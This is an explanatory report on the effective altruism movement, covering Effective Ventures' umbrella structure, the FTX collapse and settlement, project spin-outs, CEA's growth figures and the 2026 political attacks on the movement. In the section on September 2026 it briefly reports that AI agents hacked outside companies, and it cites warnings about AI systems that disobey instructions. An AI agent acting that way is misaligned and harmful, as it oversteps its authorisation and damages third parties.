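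Exit grants ease the end of a funder's support, and their sizes vary a good deal. Open Philanthropy gave Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, $300,000 over two years and then a final $150,000, equal to one more year of funding. It said it was leaving because it had paid less attention to science policy than it expected and couldn't properly judge the group's work. WaitList Zero's last $100,000 came to about $5,600 a month. Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant* records $214,425 in December 2019 to cover the global health charity's operating costs until May 2020. The charity evaluator GiveWell had decided in May 2019 to end its support, so the charity had funding for about a year after the decision.

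A one-year exit grant gives a charity enough time to approach other donors. Where one funder pays for most of a field, as in much of AI safety, the other donors may be too small to take over, and the grant then mainly covers redundancy pay and helping the programme's participants find places elsewhere. Early notice can matter as much as the money. A charity told in January that its grant will end in December has most of a year to stop hiring, let a lease lapse and finish the courses it has begun, rather than the month it would have if told in November.

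## Umbrella charities and their break-up

Open Philanthropy's grants to CEA legally went to what is now Effective Ventures (EV), a larger charity of which CEA was a project. By November 2022, EV housed ten other projects, including 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and EA Funds. This arrangement is usually called fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity (the fiscal sponsor) provides legal status, accounts and a board to projects that are not legal entities themselves.

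### What a sponsored project can decide

A sponsored project may have its own name, website, donors and chief executive, so outsiders easily mistake it for an independent charity. In practice the sponsor and the project usually share the work like this:

| Matter | Sponsor | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Holds the bank accounts and must respect donors' restrictions | Raises money and proposes a budget |
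| Staff | Employs everyone, including the project's chief executive | Chooses and manages its own team |
| Contracts and property | Signs leases and owns the project's name and website | Negotiates what it needs |
| Law | Files accounts and answers to the regulator | Supplies information and follows the sponsor's policies |
| Strategy | Can overrule the project | Normally decides for itself |

The trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity, EV UK, delegated daily operations to a director of operations and the head of each project, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. They formalised this in writing only in early 2023. The trustees remained legally responsible for all the projects and could step in. In *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, Luke Freeman, the director of Giving What We Can, one of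 the projects, says the board ordered it to stop its campaign for new pledges after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

Donors could still choose which project to support, because EV kept a separate restricted fund for each. But this left EV with little money for shared emergencies. In June 2024 EV UK had £43.3 million in total, of which £27.8 million was in projects' restricted funds and £14.7 million was held in Wytham Abbey, the conference venue near Oxford. After deducting its other property and equipment, EV UK had free reserves of minus £1.3 million.

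Keeping projects' funds separate also doesn't make the projects separate legal entities, so EV's projects weren't protected from each other's debts. When EV announced its break-up, a commenter asked why the model of Alphabet, Google's parent company, wouldn't suit it. Another replied that companies in such groups are usually distinct corporations, so one company's debts don't normally fall on the others.

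### One name for a charity and a project

Giving What We Can began in 2009 and 80,000 Hours in 2011. That year the two organisations created the Centre for Effective Altruism to be their shared legal entity. It became a company in February 2012 and a registered charity that November.

The charity repeatedly reorganised its projects. In July 2016 William MacAskill announced a reorganisation that gave Giving What We Can's work to a single CEA team, which kept the pledge and the name. CEA founded EA Funds in 2017, and the two separated in 2020 so that each could focus on fewer things. By 2022 Giving What We Can was again a separate project.

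For several years "CEA" therefore meant both the whole charity and the project inside it that ran conferences and the EA Forum. The operations team renamed itself EV Ops in September 2022, and the charity became Effective Ventures, but people remained confused, and that December Jeff Kaufman wrote a post called "CEA Disambiguation". A critic, who also wrote *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, replied that it was "very strange" that one board could influence 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, Longview Philanthropy and CEA. The concern was fair, because somebody who heard the same view from three of these organisations might reasonably have taken it as three independent opinions.

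EV had both a British and an American charity so that projects could hire staff and take tax-deductible donations in both countries. Until December 2022, EV UK was the sole member of EV US, a position of control in American non-profit law somewhat like that of a parent company. Neither charity had a chief executive, and their volunteer boards made the main decisions for projects whose combined budgets grew to over $100 million.

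Zach Robinson, who took over EV US in January 2023 and later CEA, describes the consequences in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). The group's only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered only the projects that operated in Britain. EV had no policy for cases where one project endangered the others by taking bad risks, attracting hostile publicity or running out of money. The boards had begun to discuss reforms but did little about them until FTX failed.

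### Promises from FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and was one of the effective altruism movement's most prominent donors. His FTX Foundation set up the Future Fund, which gave money to EV's projects in 2022 and promised more. EV was counting on millions over the following years.

Some EV projects spent promised money before it arrived. An independent charity that did this would soon have emptied its own bank account. Because the projects shared a legal entity, they were in effect spending EV's unrestricted money, which nobody had allocated to them. Robinson calls this embarrassing and a clear mistake.

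Two of EV UK's trustees also had roles on the donor's side. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Beckstead had held a similar double role in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to CEA. Staff at an EV project who discussed a grant with him in 2022 might not have known whether he was acting as a trustee or for the donor.

### The collapse

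FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later EV UK reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. It told the Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. The trustees set this money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, which a charity needs if it suspects that money it holds may be the proceeds of crime. By early December they had excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from all decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

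EV also restricted what its staff and trustees could say. In the first weeks, every public comment about FTX needed central approval. EV relaxed the rule in February 2023, but staff still needed permission to discuss its relationship with FTX or its legal structure. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, and EV's lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him.

The lawyers had reason to be cautious, since FTX's creditors could use careless statements against EV in court. But when managers questioned the advice, they often found it broader than necessary. Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake overall, though he thinks it seriously damaged the community's ability to understand what had happened. Because the projects shared a legal body, 80,000 Hours and GovAI would have shared the legal risk of a public statement by MacAskill, though they had little to gain from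 one.

### The private investigation and the settlement

EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. EV didn't publish the report, but Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the work, confirmed the summary of its findings in a comment on Effective Ventures' *EV updates* that December. He added that, according to witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial, only four people knew, none of them at EV. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000.

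This is good evidence about whether people knew of the fraud, but it doesn't show whether they had ignored warnings about a donor's honesty. *TIME* had reported that leaders of the movement were repeatedly warned about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. EV acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern.

In the same announcement, EV disclosed its settlement with the FTX estate, which collects the company's remaining assets for its creditors. Such an estate can often recover money that a company gave away before it failed. The two EV charities paid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK's share was about $4.2 million, so EV US must have paid about $22.5 million.

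All the settlement money had either come from FTX or came from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. Someone who gave to Giving What We Can in 2023 was therefore not unwittingly repaying FTX's creditors, and other donors had in effect replaced any FTX money that projects had already spent. A commenter pointed out that EV kept its FTX gifts from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total.

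The settlement gave EV's projects some certainty, which not every recipient has. Manifund was still in dispute with FTX over $1.5 million when it hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in September 2026. Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the appointment had gone badly wrong.

### What the Charity Commission found

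The inquiry closed on 22 May 2024. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX's collapse and had complied with their legal duty to protect the charity's property. It found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

It was more critical of how EV UK had worked before the collapse:

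- Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time.
- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, and nobody gave trustees or staff formal training on the subject.
- The charity had financial policies but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

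The Commission also examined how the trustees responded to the report about Owen Cotton-Barratt. It approved of their investigation and broadly accepted their new safeguarding policies, but gave formal advice on how to strengthen them.

EV UK said in a statement that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". This fairly summarises the trustees' conduct after the collapse but leaves out the weaknesses. The Commission said the lack of a process for identifying conflicts had exposed the charity to risk, though no issues had arisen from it in practice. Beckstead and MacAskill had resigned by the time the report came out. Both EV boards had replaced all their members by October 2024, for reasons that included burnout, an allegation of misconduct and disagreements with other leaders.

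Some members of the movement wanted a further, public investigation. Robinson doubted that it would discover much, because the people with useful information would probably speak only in confidence and the investigator could then publish little. This would make it much harder to find out who ignored which warning, particularly as a private investigator can't compel anyone to answer. Confidentiality is less of a problem for drawing lessons about procedure, since the Commission's report names none of the trustees but still identifies specific failures that other charities can check for.

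### Wytham Abbey

EV UK bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house, on 1 April 2022. Critics objected to the purchase because effective altruists ask donors to compare how much good each pound will do. The best defence was that a building, unlike a grant, can be resold. If the charity could later recover what it had paid, the real cost would be upkeep and the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

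That defence failed when EV tried to sell the house. EV had closed the project by June 2024 and listed the house that summer at its original purchase price. Property experts then advised cutting the price by a large amount. EV UK wrote off £8.6 million, more than the £8.1 million it spent on CEA in the same year, and completed the sale for £6 million in November 2025.

The venue was open for 27 months at most, so the loss on the building alone comes to more than £300,000 a month. A few workshops may have led to valuable research, but the venue would have needed remarkable results to be better value than hired rooms. EV also spent about £280,000 of central money on running costs in the year to June 2025, when the house hosted no events. Charges to the projects provided part of that central money, so some projects may have indirectly helped to maintain the house while it was empty.

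### How the projects left

In November 2023, EV UK's trustees decided to move every project into its own legal entity (a "spin-out") and to take on no new projects. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Some members suspected that the regulator, the Charity Commission, had pushed EV into the decision, but Rob Gledhill, who later ran EV UK, said the Commission had not encouraged it.

To spin out, a project has to register one or more new legal entities, recruit a board, and move its staff, visas, contracts, data and intellectual property. The sponsor can then pass on the remaining money as a grant. EV UK granted £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's British charity in the year it left.

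| Date | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2024 | Giving What We Can | Moved to its own American and British charities with new boards; a Canadian one was awaiting charitable status |
| 15 November 2024 | GovAI | Left EV UK |
| 28 February 2025 | Forethought | Left EV UK |
| 31 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Moved to a new non-profit company and a new charity |
| 11 April 2025 | Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers | Left EV UK |
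| 1 July 2025 | EA Funds | Merged with CEA inside EV |

BlueDot Impact, Longview Philanthropy and the magazine *Asterisk* also left. Giving What We Can had wanted more control over its costs and its legal and reputational risks. It soon reported that it could process some kinds of donation faster.

80,000 Hours (2025) published the most detail about its new boards. A company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. Its first five directors were:

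- Konstantin Sietzy of the UK's AI Security Institute
- Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a former 80,000 Hours manager
- Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV board member
- Joshua Rosenberg, head of the Forecasting Research Institute
- Emma Abele, former head of the AI evaluator METR

A separate charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Its first trustees were Weldon of CEA, Katie Hearsum of Longview Philanthropy, and Susan Shi, EV's general counsel, who was about to move to CEA. 80,000 Hours no longer shares CEA's legal risks, but people from CEA still have a good deal of say over its name and donations, so the new structure is less independent than the legal separation suggests. Their involvement is understandable, since they know the organisation well and few people volunteer for boards.

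### EA Funds joins CEA

Unlike the other projects, EA Funds chose to merge with CEA. Caleb Parikh, Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie gave the reasons in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* in April 2025. EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover but only two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. It made grants in many countries under complicated rules. It would have struggled to build its own legal and finance teams, while CEA was already building them. CEA also wanted to raise money from more donors, and EA Funds gave it a way to do so.

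After the merger, each fund's money could still be spent only on that fund's grants, and CEA promised not to use it for its own running costs. But the leaders acknowledged that grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests, and that they couldn't entirely prevent this. An applicant planning a rival conference has good reason to worry about it. The merger also inconvenienced grantees, because EV and CEA stopped processing new grants during June and July 2025.

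CEA had intended to merge and to leave EV on the same day, 1 July, but only the merger happened on time.

### Has CEA left?

CEA said in January 2024 that leaving EV would take 12 to 24 months. Open Philanthropy contributed $460,000 towards the cost that May through EV UK, and made a second grant through EV US. In February 2026 Robinson and Howie wrote that CEA was EV's last remaining project and hoped to leave in early to mid-2026.

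It is unclear whether the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has now left Effective Ventures. Its *What is CEA* page lists two legal entities of its own, an American charity called Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc. and a British company called Centre for Effective Altruism UK. Another page on its website describes CEA as an Effective Ventures project. CEA has probably moved its operations to the new entities by now, but registering a company doesn't by itself transfer staff or money.

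Who governs CEA depends on whether it has left EV, though Robinson is the chief executive either way. If CEA is still part of EV, it answers to EV's two boards. According to the accounts they approved in January 2026, EV UK's trustees were Lincoln Quirk, who founded a money-transfer company; Patrick Gruban, a former co-director of Effective Altruism Germany; and Eli Rose of Coefficient Giving. If CEA has left, it answers to its own board. Robinson planned for that board to have five members.

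EV is closing. Its latest British accounts no longer treat it as a going concern, and the trustees expected it to wind down in 2026 or later, once the last project had gone.

### Cheaper offices and shared risks

Fiscal sponsorship helps new projects most. Two people with an idea for a course can start teaching within weeks if their sponsor already has a bank account, a payroll and a lawyer. 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and GovAI were all once projects of EV and are now sizeable organisations, though they might have grown elsewhere too.

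The savings are harder to see in EV's later accounts. In the year to June 2024, EV UK spent £6.2 million on support, including central staff, rent and professional fees. That was 36 per cent of the £17.3 million its projects spent directly, or 21 per cent of their direct spending and grants combined. Coefficient Giving typically allows organisations 15 per cent for such costs. But the year was unusual, with professional fees of £1.7 million that fell to £0.5 million the next year, so these figures probably overstate what an umbrella normally costs.

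Breaking up an umbrella charity can increase the total number of support staff needed. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, including 9 who moved from EV's team. By comparison, EV UK had an average of 16 support staff for all its projects in the year to June 2024, not counting staff at EV US. Every new body also needs trustees. One commenter, who thought that even a small charity should have five, estimated that a decentralised movement would need several hundred board members.

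Despite these drawbacks, the projects gained separate liability. If they had been independent, the FTX estate could still have asked projects to return money they took from FTX, but its claim would not have affected projects that took none. Separate claims might also have been easier to settle. The same commenter noted that most other recipients had received far less than EV, and that lawyers who charge up to $2,000 an hour have less reason to pursue small sums. Robinson likewise argues that charities with more money are more attractive targets for lawsuits.

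The shared structure also slowed decisions. When FTX collapsed, seven people on two boards had to agree on what to do under two countries' laws. Appointing chief executives reduced the number of main decision-makers to two, but the boards still met twice a week for months. The trustees spent more time on EV than most trustees spend on their charities, but each project still got less attention than its own board would have given it.

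The arrangement made conflicts of duty inevitable. A trustee has to act in the interests of the whole charity, even when its projects want different things. For example, a grant-making project wants to avoid legal trouble, while CEA's community health team has to deal with accusations against individuals, which can easily lead to legal trouble. Robinson ran both EV US and CEA, and stepped back from decisions on which their interests differed. Rose remained a trustee of EV UK while he could influence Open Philanthropy's grants to its projects, which came to £7.1 million, or 59 per cent of EV UK's income, in the year to June 2025. The accounts disclose his role, which is better than the uncertainty about Beckstead and MacAskill, but disclosure can't remove the conflict.

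Better management could have solved some of these problems without a break-up. EV now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, requires projects to keep reserves and asks trustees to declare conflicts before every vote. Robinson doubts that the background checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX; he thinks that would have required at least an expert financial audit. He also concludes that the movement's organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. Two people who had reviewed EV's major problems replied that outside experts had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many.

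The case for separation was strong for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which were large enough to pay for their own lawyers and accountants, but it is much weaker for a project with three staff. Robinson still sees a need for fiscal sponsors, but thought starting a new one was better than repairing EV. A commenter suggested that its trustees should be people with the time and skill to supervise small projects, rather than the movement's most prominent figures. Such a sponsor would also benefit from choosing projects with similar attitudes to risk and agreeing in advance what happens if one runs out of money or wants to leave.

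CEA has meanwhile become a small umbrella charity itself by taking in EA Funds. The tension over risk soon returned and contributed to Parikh's decision to close the Long-Term Future Fund.

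## Growth of the effective altruism movement

While preparing to leave Effective Ventures, CEA made its first real effort since FTX's collapse to grow the movement. Growth can mean that more people engage with effective altruism, that more of them work in relevant jobs, that members give more money, or that more of the public knows what the movement is. The table has at least one measure of each, with dashes where there is no comparable figure.

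| Measure | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to EA Global | 1,414 | 5,988 | 4,036 | 3,460 | – |
| People who attended EA Global | – | – | – | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| People in high-impact jobs who had engaged with CEA | – | – | about 1,900 | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |
| Giving pledges at CEA's conferences (weighted) | – | – | – | 98 | 172 |
| US adults who claim to have heard of effective altruism | – | 19% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
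| US adults who can explain it | – | 2.6% | about 1% | under 1% | about 1% |

Applications to EA Global more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, then fell by 42 per cent in two years. The 2024 figure was still almost two and a half times that of 2019. When Zach Robinson set out CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, he likewise said that the movement was still larger than in 2021, before FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame made it grow, though he based this on data that CEA was still collecting.

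### CEA's engagement funnel

At the start of 2025, CEA built an engagement funnel, which sorts people into stages from first contact with a movement to a career or donation based on it. Li and colleagues used the funnel to measure that year's growth. People count as "exploring" if they view at least three pages of the movement's main website, click on a link in its newsletter, log in to the EA Forum or attend an introductory event. They count as "actively involved" if they finish an introductory course or attend an EAGx conference. The next stage, "committing to impact", includes people who attend EA Global and highly engaged members of student groups. The last stage is for people in high-impact jobs.

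| Stage | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Goal for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% | 63,800 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% | 11,000 |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% | 5,400 |
| In a high-impact job | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% | about 3,000 |

The growth rates here are calculated from the rounded counts, so they differ slightly from CEA's own, which are 25 per cent for each of the first three stages. Either way, CEA far exceeded its targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent. It had set those targets by asking the head of each programme what an ambitious but achievable year would look like. The targets were forecasts of what CEA could manage, so beating them doesn't show that the movement grew as much as it needed to.

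The stages are nested, so everyone in a later stage also counts in the earlier ones. Someone who attends EA Global, for example, counts as committing, involved and exploring. The total for 2025 is therefore 58,000 people, of whom 48,000 only explored. The count restarts each January, so a person who went to EA Global in 2024 and only read the newsletter in 2025 drops back to exploring.

Most of the growth in the exploring stage may have come from one website, which CEA had redesigned that year to make it easier to understand and act on. The number of visitors who viewed at least three pages rose by about 9,200, while the whole stage grew by 11,000. CEA can't identify these visitors, so it has to guess how many it has already counted elsewhere. Three page views are a weak sign of interest, and the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1 per cent.

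EA Global and the student groups account for at most 3,300 of the 4,900 people in the committing stage in 2025. The other 1,600 or more probably qualified through their jobs, since each stage's count includes everyone in the last stage.

Several percentages that CEA printed for individual programmes don't match the numbers beside them:

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | Growth as printed | Growth recalculated |
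|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |
| Introductory fellowships at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| Highly engaged members at pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |
| Highly engaged members at other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 135% | 38% |

In the last three rows, somebody seems to have divided one year's figure by the other's and not subtracted the original 100 per cent. The mistakes make the student groups look much more successful than they were, though doubling the number of graduates at pilot universities is still a good result.

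A reader of CEA's report noted that growth of 25 per cent is less impressive if the figures often swing by 10 or 20 per cent. CEA has so far published stage totals only for 2024 and 2025, so outsiders cannot check how much they usually vary. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers in February 2026, but only about 14,500 had clicked on a link during 2025, which is why CEA prefers to count active readers.

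### People in high-impact jobs

For the last stage, CEA uses public LinkedIn data to count people who hold what it considers a high-impact job and who were in an earlier stage in the previous three calendar years. A government AI adviser who clicked on one newsletter link in 2023 could therefore count in 2025. CEA's data supplier had a problem in November 2025, so the growth rate for the full year is partly extrapolated.

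About 30 per cent of the increase, or some 135 people, came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs and engaged with CEA for the first time. CEA can't have helped them get hired, though it may have helped them do their jobs better. The other 315 or so moved into high-impact jobs after engaging with CEA. Li and colleagues explicitly do not claim that CEA caused these moves, since many other programmes support people who change career. Selection inflates the figure, as it does a fellowship's placement rate.

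The jobs figure also responds slowly to CEA's work. Li and colleagues think it mostly reflects what CEA did in 2023 and 2024, when CEA wasn't trying to grow. They guess it rose by about 20 per cent in 2024 as well, which would put the 2023 figure at about 1,900. If people kept moving into these jobs at the same rate while attendance at CEA's programmes fell, the number of people in the early stages poorly predicts how many will change career soon.

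80,000 Hours' estimate of the AI safety workforce covers a longer period, from 2017 to 2025, but it is limited to one cause and includes people with no connection to effective altruism.

### CEA's staff and spending

CEA had 34 staff at the start of 2024, 42 at the end of that year and 66 at the end of 2025. Of the 38 people who joined in 2025, 13 transferred from EA Funds or Effective Ventures. Spending rose by 7 per cent to $21.8 million, or by 0.4 per cent excluding the newly acquired EA Funds and Trajan House. CEA could add so many staff because it spent less on other things and because salaries had been a fairly small part of its budget.

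The figures for 2024 are harder to reconcile. Robinson reported that CEA had cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24 per cent, which would leave about $18.7 million. But the increase that Robinson and Howie reported for 2025 implies that CEA spent about $20.4 million in 2024. The two reports probably include different costs.

Li and colleagues also compared each stage's growth with the growth in its costs. Spending on the involved stage fell by 7 per cent, and the cost per person fell by about a quarter. The committing stage cost 3 per cent more in total but about 18 per cent less per person. Spending on the exploring stage rose by 24 per cent, about as fast as the number of people. With marketing and communications included, spending rose by 59 per cent and the cost per person by nearly 30 per cent.

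CEA leaves marketing out of the lower figure because much of it aims to improve the movement's reputation. Effective Altruism Netherlands also calculated its costs with and without this kind of work. Its director, James Herbert, reported that its introductory programme cost about €149 for each of 87 people who completed it, counting teaching and direct advertising, or €471 including public awareness work. He suggested tracking both figures because awareness work, if useful, should eventually reduce the cost of recruiting people.

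### Pledges and donations

At CEA's conferences in 2025, 151 people pledged to give a tenth of their income and 205 made trial pledges. Giving What We Can counts a trial as a tenth of a full pledge, so the weighted total was 171.5, up from 97.7 in 2024. The organisation estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 in effective donations that the person would not otherwise have made, so the 2025 pledges should produce about $2.6 million.

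A year earlier, Robinson had reported that 203 pledges at 11 conferences would generate $9.8 million in lifetime donations, or about $48,000 per pledge, counting trial pledges. The older figure seems to include donations that people would have made anyway, so it isn't comparable with the new one, and the difference between them doesn't reflect a collapse in giving.

The movement's funding and membership can grow at different rates. Robinson writes that giving lost prestige in the movement while FTX was rich, because members began to think that money was almost unlimited and their own donations hardly mattered. The movement was attracting newcomers quickly then. After FTX collapsed, several organisations turned back to fundraising, and the Animal Welfare Fund had its best year in 2025 under its new full-time chair. The movement depends on a few very large donors, so its total giving can rise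 or fall sharply even if the number of donors stays the same.

### How many Americans have heard of it

People often say that they recognise a term when they don't. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* attributes this mostly to a wish not to look ignorant. Rethink Priorities therefore also asks people to explain what effective altruism means, and counts only those whose answers show that they know. It also asks about "globally neutral advocacy", a term it invented. In 2025, 8 per cent of Americans claimed to have heard of the invented term, compared with 12 per cent for effective altruism.

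In 2023, the polling company YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* called the result "exceptionally unlikely to be true", since its researchers' own survey that October found that only about 1 per cent could clearly explain the idea. The figure had been 2.6 per cent in 2022, but the researchers suspected that this was too high and later added checks for people who looked up the answer. The apparent fall may therefore be due to the change in method. There is no sign that FTX's collapse made effective altruism widely known.

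*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports the most recent results in this series, from a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twenty per cent said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, but only about 1 per cent had heard of 80,000 Hours. Of those who knew about effective altruism, between 65 and 70 per cent viewed it favourably and 20 to 28 per cent unfavourably. People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower.

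These opinions come from very few people, only 56 respondents if about 1 per cent of the sample passed the strict test. *Pulse 2024* reported that 51 per cent of those who passed the same test had favourable views and 38 per cent had unfavourable ones, but Elsey and Moss found no statistically reliable change between the two years.

The researchers also read a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. Fifty-seven per cent liked the idea and 7 per cent disliked it. Support was 50 per cent among Republicans and 67 per cent among Democrats. Since 2024, it had fallen most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The description emphasised cost-effective charities and mentioned AI only as an example of a long-term risk, which is very different from what people will hear if they first learn of the movement from a politician.

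### Fast or careful growth

In 2024 CEA deliberately gave growth low priority while it hired staff and cut costs. Robinson then made growth the centre of what he calls CEA's "stewardship" of the movement, meaning that CEA takes more responsibility for the movement's size, reputation and funding without claiming to own it. He argued that attendance had fallen only modestly when nobody was trying to raise it, so a serious effort to grow might succeed. Most of the people CEA interviewed because it considered them important to the movement also wanted faster growth. Their answers are useful evidence of support, but people who run or fund the movement's organisations are likely to favour expansion.

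CEA says it wants to avoid "boom and bust". Robinson warns that growing too fast could bring in bad actors, lower the quality of discussion, and give newcomers a bad experience. EA Global applications rose and fell around 2022, which supports his caution, although most of the fall was probably due to FTX rather than the speed of the earlier growth.

People who expect decisive events in AI within a few years have a reason to want faster growth. CEA's goal for 2026 is 10 per cent growth in each of the four stages, less than half of what it achieved in three of them in 2025. It wanted to use the year to improve its programmes before a much larger expansion from 2027. At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, recruits who join a year later are worth a fifth less, so the delay is worthwhile only if the preparation makes later recruitment considerably more effective.

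### Faithful ideas or wide reach

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) spreads effective altruism through websites and online conferences, which reach many people briefly, and through weekly reading groups, which reach a handful of students at a time but let an experienced member correct misunderstandings. In 2025, 2,630 people attended its virtual events, a large share of them at a free online conference. CEA invested in its pilot university groups although they added few people to its totals, and held back from advertising its board of job and volunteering opportunities because it wasn't sure the service was good enough.

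Advocates of slower, more faithful teaching worry that the ideas lose their qualifications as they spread. For example, the question of whether a donation could prevent more suffering if it went to helping farmed shrimp can quickly turn into a claim that shrimp matter more than people. Others worry that the public will hear about the movement whether or not its members explain it. Robinson thinks members said too little after FTX and "let critics define us".

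CEA's new career course is an intensive four-day bootcamp. Its designers also considered building on CEA's usual eight-week format. The shorter course is a compromise that suits people with jobs, who may not be able to commit to two months. CEA could find out what participants lose in the shorter format by asking graduates of both courses, six months after they finish, to explain how they would choose between two causes.

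### Principles or a single cause

CEA's board was open to a change of direction when it was looking for a new chief executive. Robinson chose a "principles-first" approach, which teaches people how to compare causes and lets them decide which to work on. He decided against closing CEA, breaking it up or turning it into an AI organisation.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It kept its older advice on other problems online but planned to add much less to it. The charity believed that human-level AI might arrive by 2030 and that few people were preparing for it. On that view, advising someone on a career in global health takes time away from more urgent work.

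The two decisions can fit together, with CEA introducing people to several causes and 80,000 Hours advising those who choose AI. But 80,000 Hours was also one of the main ways people first heard of effective altruism, and someone who now comes to it with an interest in malaria will find an organisation focused mostly on AI. CEA will also find it much easier than 80,000 Hours to change course if AI turns out to be less dangerous than expected.

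CEA's neutrality has limits in practice. Robinson told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health has received much more money for years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). A principles-first group may still lead newcomers towards AI if its speakers, job advertisements and most admired members are mainly concerned with it.

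### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026 the movement became a target of the US government. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. President Trump, who wanted faster development, called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to effective altruism were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation.

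*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo circulating in the White House, in which a political adviser to Trump accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. AFP later called it a White House memo, but the adviser didn't work at the White House.

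The memo also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a builder of the movement's network. He and his sister Daniela, the company's president, reject the label "effective altruist". Anthropic has close personal links to effective altruism, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent member of the movement who used to lead Open Philanthropy. These links show that the movement influenced the company's founders and early staff, but not that it directs the company.

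Nolan and Forlini (2026) argue in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider public worry about AI. The movement is a convenient target for hostile politicians because its survey results are close to the caricature of its members. In its 2024 survey, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, about 69 per cent were male and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not describe every member.

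Nolan and Forlini also note that worry about AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cite a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The campaign was less than two weeks old at the time, and the hacking incidents were in the news, so this is poor evidence that the attacks backfired. The attacks could still damage the movement without changing anyone's mind about AI, for example if officials avoid hiring people associated with it.

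### Replies and other critics

Singer (2026) replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that most people who know the movement's ideas support them, whereas Trump's approval ratings were close to record lows. The first claim agrees with the 2025 poll, but the comparison is unfair because almost every American has an opinion of Trump, while the movement's approval comes from the small and unusually educated minority who have heard of it.

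Singer's stronger argument is that the movement has led to $1.4 billion in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which should save over 340,000 lives. He contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Some of those donors may never have thought of themselves as effective altruists, but even a fraction of that total would be a serious answer to the charge that the movement neglects living people. Singer also argues that the movement's members warned about AI systems that disobey instructions long before the recent hacks.

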